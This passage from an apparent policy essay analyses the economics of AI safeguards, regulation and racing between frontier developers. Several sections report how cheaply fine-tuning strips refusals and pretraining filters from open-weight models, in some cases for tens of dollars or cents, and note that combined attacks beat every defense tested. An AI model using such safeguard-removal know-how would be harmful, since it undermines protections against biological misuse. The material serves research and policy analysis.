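Cheaper classifiers help closed services most, because an open-weight developer can publish a classifier alongside its model but can't make anyone use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone with the weights can trivially disable such a safeguard. They still think a published classifier is useful, because it prevents accidental misuse, deters unskilled attackers and gives honest companies a starting point for their own safeguards. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, so it reflects an entrant's view.

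Training a model to refuse harmful requests has a similar weakness. Anyone who gets the model's weights also gets the refusals, but a small amount of further training can remove them, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode a model's safety training.

A developer can respond by releasing the weights later. Z.AI first let selected security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. During the hosted stage, a developer can benefit from cheaper classifiers as much as a closed laboratory can, but it loses that benefit for every copy that people run themselves.

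### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Filtering the training data works differently, because users can't extract information that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, mentioned earlier for how little computing its filtering needs, is the main test of whether this protection lasts once people have the weights.

To remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the researchers had a language model compile a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of them. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and were kept without further checks. The full version of the filter then used a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. At $4 per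 chip-hour, that is about $11,500, or 12 cents per thousand requests if the entrant in the worked example spread the cost over one year. The researchers also published their code and models.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On a demanding version of a biological knowledge test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Next, they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps, but *Deep Ignorance* reports substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps.

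The filtered models also continued to lack the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. Firms can therefore adapt open filtered models to their own business without accidentally undoing the filter, and they get this safeguard at no cost.

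A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with that problem, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Teaching the models false information about biological threats gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

Ten thousand steps does not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take about ten hours on one H200 chip, or $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable training text and knows how to use it. On these figures, building the filter cost more than 200 times as much as removing it. One person who removes it can also share the resulting model with everyone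 else.

### Can filtering be made to last?

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters by removing viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79, and most of the necessary data is public. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models, but nobody can safely extrapolate that far from 3 billion parameters.

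Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could have learned as much medicine as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

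Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is good for safety but may favor developers that can afford large training runs. Rathi and Radford also found that even a poor classifier could filter effectively if the developer set it to remove more text and trained the model with enough computation. An entrant might save money on the classifier this way, but an incumbent could more easily afford the extra training.

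Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and trained models to be bad at the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting such text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring it up to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data, about 20 times the 100,000 needed with filtering alone. For their smallest model, the number only tripled. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed.

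Even the improved model was easy to retrain. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, training on 2.09 million tokens would take one H100 chip less than a minute and cost about four cents. *Deep Ignorance* reports very different figures, but it used a larger model, another subject and a question-answering test, so the figures can't show which method is stronger. The growth with model size is encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi, at a Swiss university, have published their code for anyone to try.

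Only a developer that trains a model from scratch can filter what the model learns, so a firm that adapts someone else's model gets whatever filtering the original developer chose. For an open-weight developer, filtering provides a safeguard that stays in every copy and needs no staff to run it. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defenses available, though they recommend combining it with others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of training data as an unsolved problem in the field.

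Entrants that filter their training data may also undo some of the benefit by training on text from other developers' models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used text generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. This is a cheap way to catch up, but if the other model learned from unfiltered data, its output could bring back knowledge that the entrant had removed. The entrant would therefore need to filter the generated text as well.

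### Renting a model with safeguards included

Firms that rent an AI model depend on how much its provider spends on safety. In Tsoy's economic model, one provider serves several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety data to train on. The firms then negotiate their access fees, decide how much safety data of their own to add, and compete for sales.

A firm's own data suits its business better than the provider's general data. In the model, the firm's effective amount of safety data is

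k + n^ρ

where k is the number of data points the firm adds, n is the number the provider uses, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's work. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the firm wants the equivalent of 150 of its own data points. If the provider uses 10,000, they are worth 100 to the firm, which adds another 50. If the provider increases its data to 14,400, they are worth 120, and the firm adds only 30.

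The provider's extra work has saved the firm money without making its product safer. Safety improves only when the provider does more than the firm would have paid for. At 40,000 data points, the provider's data is worth 200 to the firm, which then adds nothing. The provider may find this worthwhile if it has enough customers, because the same training benefits all of them.

However, the provider may spend less on safety training than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it pays the full cost and gets back only part of the benefit through fees. If the firms pay a subscription and have the same bargaining power as the provider, it receives half of the benefit. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but this doesn't happen on its own because each firm negotiates separately. The firms themselves tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit,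 because each is trying to win customers from the others.

In Tsoy's model, the provider also invests more when customer firms pay a subscription than when they pay per token. A per-token fee makes each use more expensive, so the firms use the AI less. A subscription avoids this and leaves more profit for the provider and the firms to share. Subscriptions may be a problem for very small firms, which usually prefer to pay only for what they use.

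The model covers everyday failures, such as bad advice or toxic language, and excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the firms are alike and that only they lose money or reputation when something goes wrong. In practice, a well-known provider has its own reputation to protect, which probably makes it somewhat more careful. But its general safeguards may still suit a small customer with unusual needs poorly, such as the start-up that sells an assistant to chemists.

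Renting also gives the provider considerable control. It can update the safeguards for all its customers at once, which helps when someone finds a new attack. Users of an open-weight model have to install each fix themselves, and some won't. But the provider can raise its prices, change what the model refuses or end a customer's access. The customer may have built its product around safeguards it can't inspect or take elsewhere.

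A downloaded tool offers some protection against this. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* stresses that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard now that it is public, although OpenAI doesn't have to keep improving it. A firm can rent its main model and add a free classifier that applies the firm's own policy. The firm then pays for some screening twice, but it can keep the classifier and the policy if it changes providers.

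## When a cheap technique becomes a required standard

A firm that can download a free classifier will find it hard to explain why it doesn't use one. An American court decided a similar case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in 1932. Two tugs had each lost a barge of coal in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because an adequate radio had become cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

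Hand later put this reasoning into a formula. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of the accident times the loss it would cause. When a safety technique gets cheaper, B falls, so omitting the technique is more likely to count as negligence. If courts applied the formula to each AI developer separately, it would require less of small ones, because a firm with a hundredth of the traffic prevents roughly a hundredth of the everyday harm with the same fixed work. This difference would be smaller for catastrophes, which a single user might cause. But regulators, corporate customers and industry bodies tend to write one standard for everyone, and they often base it on what the leading firms already do.

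### When the standard costs more than the technique saves

In the earlier example, the cost of running a classifier falls from 50 cents to about 2 cents per thousand requests. Suppose that each classifier also needs a red-teaming contest with $95,000 a year in prizes, and that a regulator, seeing that classifiers now cost almost nothing to run, requires separate ones for several kinds of danger. The incumbent still serves 10 billion requests a year and the entrant 100 million.

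| Cost per 1,000 requests | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, old version | 51 cents | $1.45 |
| One classifier, new version | 3 cents | 97 cents |
| Two classifiers, new version | 6 cents | $1.94 |
| Five classifiers, new version | 14 cents | $4.84 |

The entrant pays more than it did originally once the rule requires two classifiers, while the incumbent pays more only once the rule requires 18. The thresholds differ because the newer classifier saves the incumbent 94% and the entrant only 33%, since most of the entrant's cost is the contest. In general, if a technique cuts a firm's cost for each piece of safety work by a share s, and the standard multiplies the number of pieces by k, the firm pays more when k is greater than 1/(1 − s). The same rule can therefore raise one firm's total cost and lower the other's.

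A company with a margin of $20 per thousand requests could absorb an extra $3.39 in costs, though it would hurt. A rule that also required outside audits, a compliance department and months of testing could do much more harm.

### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a large firm might welcome such a rule. A firm can profit by making its rivals' production more expensive, because rivals with higher costs sell less and charge more. Unlike predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first or its rivals to leave the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at little cost to the firm that lobbied for it.

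The rule usually raises the large firm's costs too. Let P be the price at which the firm can sell its present output q, given how much its rivals supply, and let C be its total cost. The firm gains if

ΔP > ΔC/q

so the price it can get has to rise by more than its own average cost. If this holds at the firm's present output, the firm is better off even before it adjusts how much it sells.

In the original worked example, the stricter standard costs each firm another $10 million a year, which is $1 per thousand requests for the incumbent and $100 for the entrant. The incumbent profits from the rule if it can then raise its price by more than $1 per thousand requests.

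A higher fixed cost lets incumbents charge more only if it drives rivals out or keeps them from entering. A higher per-use cost works faster, because rivals pass at least some of it on to customers at once. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continue to undercut one another, losing one small competitor may hardly affect prices, in which case each will have paid $10 million without being able to charge much more. The theory is most worrying where the incumbents already compete weakly, or where the rule keeps out a whole class of rivals, such as open-weight developers.

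### Market concentration after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, is probably the best-studied recent broad technology rule that applied to both large and small firms. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a small firm could in principle face a fine larger than its annual revenue.

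Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement in *Privacy and Market Concentration*. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and relative concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it, and from the growing relative shares of Google and Facebook.

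By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, though they persisted in advertising, the category regulators were examining most closely. The study is therefore better evidence of a sudden, partly temporary shift than of permanent entrenchment.

*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from twelve months before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, to six months after it. Web technology vendors of every size lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew in advertising and analytics. Websites that the law didn't bind also reduced their use of vendors, which suggests that a legal standard can spread through commercial habits beyond the firms it covers.

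In both studies, the customers made the choice. A website that shares visitors' data with a careless vendor can get into trouble itself, so a well-known vendor may seem safer than a small one that complies just as well. A bank choosing an AI supplier might reason the same way. If so, cheaper compliance wouldn't help a small supplier much, because the supplier would still lack a way to prove that it complies.

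Effects on entry may have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, they also estimate that consumers' total benefit from apps fell by about a third in the long run. The exits are hard to attribute to the law with confidence because Google also removes apps for its own reasons. The loss to consumers is even harder to estimate because it depends on how good the missing apps would have been. But the fall in entry is what we would expect from the earlier calculation of a minimum volume.

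None of these studies tests what happens when a technique becomes cheap and is then required, because the GDPR did not follow a sudden fall in the cost of protecting privacy. They show what a uniform standard can do to small firms when compliance is still expensive.

### YouTube's Content ID

Copyright filtering follows the sequence more closely. YouTube introduced Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and the system compares every new upload with digital fingerprints of those copies. If an upload matches, the owner can block the video, track its audience or collect advertising revenue from it. In *How Google Fights Piracy* (2018), Google said it had invested more than $100 million in Content ID, including staff and computing.

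Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform has to remove infringing material when the owner complains, but has no general duty to look for it. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that some large platforms had adopted filtering and other measures the law didn't require. Smaller services worried that courts and copyright owners would come to expect the same of them.

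Smaller platforms didn't have to build their own Content ID, because they could license a fingerprinting service from Audible Magic, which YouTube had used before developing its own system. Engstrom and Feamster (2017), in *The Limits of Filtering*, put the license fee for a medium-sized file-sharing company at $10,000 to $12,000 a month. Google's $100 million, spread over eleven years, comes to about $9 million a year, or roughly 70 times the license fee. The fee is still a lot for a start-up with little revenue, and it doesn't cover fitting the service to a platform or dealing with wrongly blocked users. Engstrom and Feamster also stress that such tools can't tell whether a use is lawful and handle only certain kinds of media. A platform for software or 3D designs could therefore have been expected to filter when there was no tool it could buy.

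Content ID also earns money for YouTube, which shares the advertising revenue on videos that copyright owners choose to leave up. A small platform with few advertisers would pay for filtering but earn little of this revenue.

In 2019, the European Union turned some of these expectations into law. Article 17 of its copyright directive requires platforms to make their best efforts to keep specified works off their services, in line with "high industry standards of professional diligence". The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in 2022 that platforms that receive many uploads would have to use automatic filters to meet this duty. Many platforms therefore had no practical way to obey the law without using a technique that one of their competitors had adopted voluntarily.

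The directive exempts services from most of the duty if they are less than three years old and have annual turnover below €10 million, though they have to do more once they pass 5 million monthly visitors. For other services, what counts as best efforts depends partly on their size and on the cost of suitable tools.

YouTube campaigned against the article, which shows that incumbents do not always welcome rules they can already meet. Susan Wojcicki, its chief executive at the time, argued in 2018 that no company could accept the financial risk, because a single video may contain works whose owners are unknown or disagree. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, YouTube apparently expected its own costs to rise by more than it could gain from its rivals' difficulties.

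### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The largest AI companies now face the same suspicion. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organization to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, with industry input.

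On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had spelled out its enforcement powers.

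*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the report. The White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The working group was still debating whether the new body should run tests itself and how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models.

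Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already objected to the idea. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on September 13, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the large laboratories' plan a cartel. The essay compares the plan with credit ratings. In 1975, the SEC gave official status to three rating agencies without publishing criteria for how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still three. Those three later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. According to Lawrence White's 2010 history of the industry, the SEC did recognize four more agencies in between, but mergers brought the number back down. The comparison still suits the plan to certify AI auditors. If the new body approves only a few, those few can charge high prices, which will be hardest for entrants to afford.

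Other critics focus on the companies' motives. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, Doctorow (2026) argues that the American giants want to stop fighting one another and get protection from Chinese competitors. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the large US laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial lead. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has accused the AI giants of wanting "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

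The companies can reasonably answer some of these points. Hassabis argued that the body would need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The companies first asked for federal oversight, and settled for less when the government didn't act. People with no obvious commercial motive share the companies' fears. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Bilal Chughtai, a former DeepMind researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone.

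Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that a cartel could form, because technology executives are too competitive and Zuckerberg does not want to join one. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, reports that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter from Huang in July supporting open-weight models. Signing a letter takes little effort, but it would be odd for a company to sign this one while trying to get such models banned.

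The request for federal oversight is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks, since a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would also prefer a rule with the force of law. A standard's design matters more than the motives behind it, because the same standard costs an entrant as much whether the people who wrote it were sincerely afraid of AI or wanted to keep entrants out.

The reported design would affect the incumbents first. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers will probably not face assessment in the first round, though they could later if their models pass a capability threshold. That spares them the cost for now, but it may also leave them with no say in standards that will eventually apply to them, which some people in the industry fear. Even while membership is voluntary, corporate customers or insurers could start to ask for the body's approval, much as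 websites chose well-known vendors after the GDPR.

How the body charges its members could matter as much as its standards. If it costs $50 million a year and ten members split the bill equally, each pays $5 million. That is 50 cents per thousand requests for the incumbent in the worked example and $50 per thousand for the entrant. If members paid in proportion to their traffic, both would pay the same amount per request. FINRA, the model the laboratories chose, already does something similar by basing part of its fees on each firm's income.

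Some safety advocates dislike the plan for a different reason. In *the path for federal frontier ai governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that companies which might benefit from weak oversight can't be the ones to write them. It therefore calls for mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets. Gomez and ARI agree that the leading laboratories shouldn't write the standards, but Gomez fears the rules would be too hard on competitors, while ARI fears they would be too easy on the laboratories themselves. Both could be right if the rules required expensive paperwork and little actual safety.

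### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, propose what they call an automatability trigger. A legislature would pass a safety rule now, but the rule would take effect only when AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. The two usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a bargain in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit in advance to accepting it later.

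The working paper *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives the example of an imaginary law on biological weapons. The law would fine anyone who exported a model's weights without authorization if the model's training used more than $10 million of computation and the model substantially helps someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. "Substantially" means that the model raises the person's chance of success by 50%, or cuts the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet. Developers currently rely heavily on human experts to measure this, which a large firm can afford but a smaller one perhaps can't.

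Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could determine whether the law covers a given model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. Every firm subject to the law would have to be able to use the system on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation. The system would also have to produce a clear summary for a person to review. O'Keefe and Frazier put all the numbers in brackets, as examples for lawmakers to adjust.

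The price limit is the main attraction for small firms. A $10,000 test is 0.1% of the cost of the smallest training run the law covers. An entrant that tests four models a year pays $40,000, or 40 cents per thousand requests. The incumbent pays less than half a cent per thousand requests for the same tests, but the difference is too small to keep anyone out of the market.

Existing laws instead protect small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which cost roughly $100 million in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms reach such a threshold. If the price halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million after three years and $18 million after five. A trigger based on the cost of compliance avoids this problem because it limits what each firm pays, rather than using computation to estimate what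 the firm can afford.

However, the $10,000 covers only the test. If the test finds that a model is dangerous, the developer can't export the weights without permission. A company that sells access to its own service can operate without exporting them, but an open-weight developer may have to give up the release. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* also lists requirements that automation can't remove, such as human red-teaming or a compulsory waiting period before a release. If Goldstein and Salib are right that an equally good model becomes cheap to train within six months, an entrant's model could lose most of its value during a six-month wait.

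The law might also start too late. O'Keefe and Frazier expect that AI systems too weak to automate compliance will usually be too weak to be very dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. That seems plausible for AI agents that might escape their developers' control, but less convincing for biology, where a specialized model could be dangerous long before any system could judge it with 99% accuracy. O'Keefe and Frazier also admit that their clause doesn't force the Secretary of Commerce to make the decision, so an administration that opposed regulation could postpone it well beyond what legislators intended. Lawmakers could add a provision to prevent this.

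The error rates would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an examiner would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. Nobody has such a collection, and building one would be reckless. False positives would be easier to measure but could still harm developers. If 10 models out of 1,000 were truly dangerous, a system that just met the standard would flag those 10 and about 10 harmless ones, so about half of the developers it stopped would have done nothing wrong. An incumbent can afford to contest the result, but even a delay might ruin a small open-weight developer.

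O'Keefe and Frazier also worry that only a few vendors will offer suitable systems and that they will charge too much. The sample clause limits the price only when the law takes effect, so a vendor could raise it afterwards unless the law said otherwise. The leading laboratories may be the most likely vendors, since they have the most capable models. In that case, an entrant would have to submit its unreleased model to a competitor for testing. An incumbent with the only adequate system could also influence when the law took effect by offering the system for sale or keeping it for its own use. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that regulators might approve such systems only when there are several competing vendors, which would weaken any one company's control but could delay the law further.

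## Whether a narrower gap makes AI safer

A smaller gap between incumbents and entrants gives customers more choice and makes it harder for a few firms to dominate. But AI safety researchers have long worried that companies with close rivals neglect safety. If that's true, helping entrants catch up could make everyone less safe.

### Why close races may be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth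 0 to every team.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then the chance that its AI works. If it accepts defeat instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can afford precautions only up to the level at which the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

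With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the lead halves, the risk rises to 70%. Two teams that are exactly tied take no precautions.

More teams also mean more risk here, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

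Whether a narrower gap makes AI safer depends on what the teams know. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which also studies states, finds that a laggard that is not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

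### When firms can buy safety

In the 2013 model, teams can't buy more safety, only give up speed for it. Jensen and colleagues let firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's performance p and safety s are

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

The firm uses X_p of its computing for performance and X_s for safety. B is its skill at turning computing into performance, and β sets how quickly the returns diminish. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times the computing to double its performance. A and α are the equivalents for safety. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the firm uses more computing for safety.

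Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s). An s of 9 means a 90% chance. A firm's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance of all firms. The winner gets a prize if there is no disaster, and a disaster harms every firm.

A cheaper safety technique raises A, because the firm gets more safety from the same amount of computing. If α is 0.5 and A doubles, the firm needs only a quarter of the computing to get the same safety as before.

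Jensen and colleagues mainly studied changes in the price of computing, which affects performance as well as safety. For identical firms, they found that more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. If a firm multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, four times as much computing lowers the odds of safety by 29%, because the extra performance reduces safety more than the extra safety work increases it. With θ at 0.5, the same increase in computing raises the odds by 41%.

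They then made one firm twice as productive as the other and tried halving the price of computing for one of them. When performance and safety conflict strongly, helping the stronger firm is safer than closing the gap. Its larger lead reduces the competitive pressure on it, so it can spend more on safety, whereas the weaker firm would use the help to compete harder. If the conflict is severe enough, it is best to help neither. When the conflict is weak, both firms are willing to invest in safety, and helping the weaker one does no such harm. Helping the weaker firm can even be the better choice if each firm might cause a disaster independently, because a widening gap would push the weaker firm to skimp on safety.

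An important limitation, which Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that firms in the model can't enter the race or fully leave it. The model therefore doesn't cover a technique that makes entry affordable for the first time, or one that keeps a struggling laboratory in business. Jensen and colleagues also found their results by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so the results are patterns in those solutions and haven't been proved in general.

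### Risk compensation

In the model behind *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), competition between AI companies can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer (risk compensation). Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that seatbelts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite this, but that AI companies also have rivals to beat. A company that learns to make its present system safer can instead build a more powerful one at the old level of risk.

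Companies can't exchange extra safety for performance if they are already at a performance boundary, where further performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Among more careful companies, a small improvement may encourage recklessness, and only a large one is sure to help.

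The equations from Jensen and colleagues also give a rough estimate of the offset. For two identical firms with α at 0.5 and θ at 0, each with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, doubling A would cut that chance to 5.3% if neither firm changed its spending. But each firm would then find it worthwhile to cut its computing for safety by about a third, so the chance would fall only to 6.3%. That cut would offset a little over a fifth of the improvement.

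*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a somewhat larger offset using a very different model. In it, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At baseline, they put half of their computing into capability research, take 18 months, and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the pace stayed the same, the risk would fall to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising capability research to 61% of their computing, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements tested, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Even with this offset, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk to 44%.

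The 75% figure is a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has estimated the offset from the behavior of real laboratories. But a partial loss seems more likely than a total one, because competition would cancel a breakthrough completely only if companies could turn nearly all of the new safety into performance that wins them the race.

Faster progress in safety may also make it easier for rivals to agree to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed up to a maximum, while safety advances at a fraction g of that maximum. The firms are in danger whenever the more capable one gets ahead of safety. In the simplest version of the model, where the danger doesn't grow with distance, two firms that are level do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if the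 yearly rate of disaster from racing is at least

(1 − g) × G

where G is the yearly growth in profits when both race. If G is 10% and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the rate has to be at least 5%. If safety advances at 80% of the maximum, 2% is enough. Firms that would do better by keeping pace may still race, however, because each can gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms possibly could.

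### More developers at the frontier

If cheaper safety lowers the cost of entry, more companies may join the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The reason, according to an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, is that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

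The number of firms also determines whether extra resources are dangerous. Below the threshold, giving a firm more resources makes AI safer because the firm can pursue both aims, but above it, extra resources add to the risk. A cheaper safety technique is not quite the same as extra resources, but it does free some, so it may well do more good in an industry of three frontier developers than in one of ten.

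Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of laboratories. The risk is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that an additional laboratory doesn't by itself add risk if all of them keep the same pace. The total risk still rises when Gan instead assigns each laboratory a fixed risk of its own.

Apart from racing, having more developers makes it more likely that one will misjudge a risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a 2026 paper, calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious person may decide what happens to everyone, even when all involved are trying to be responsible. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a disastrous system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

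Some new entrants could make AI safer, though. According to the Harris School article, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private developers to be more careful too.

### What people do when they fall behind

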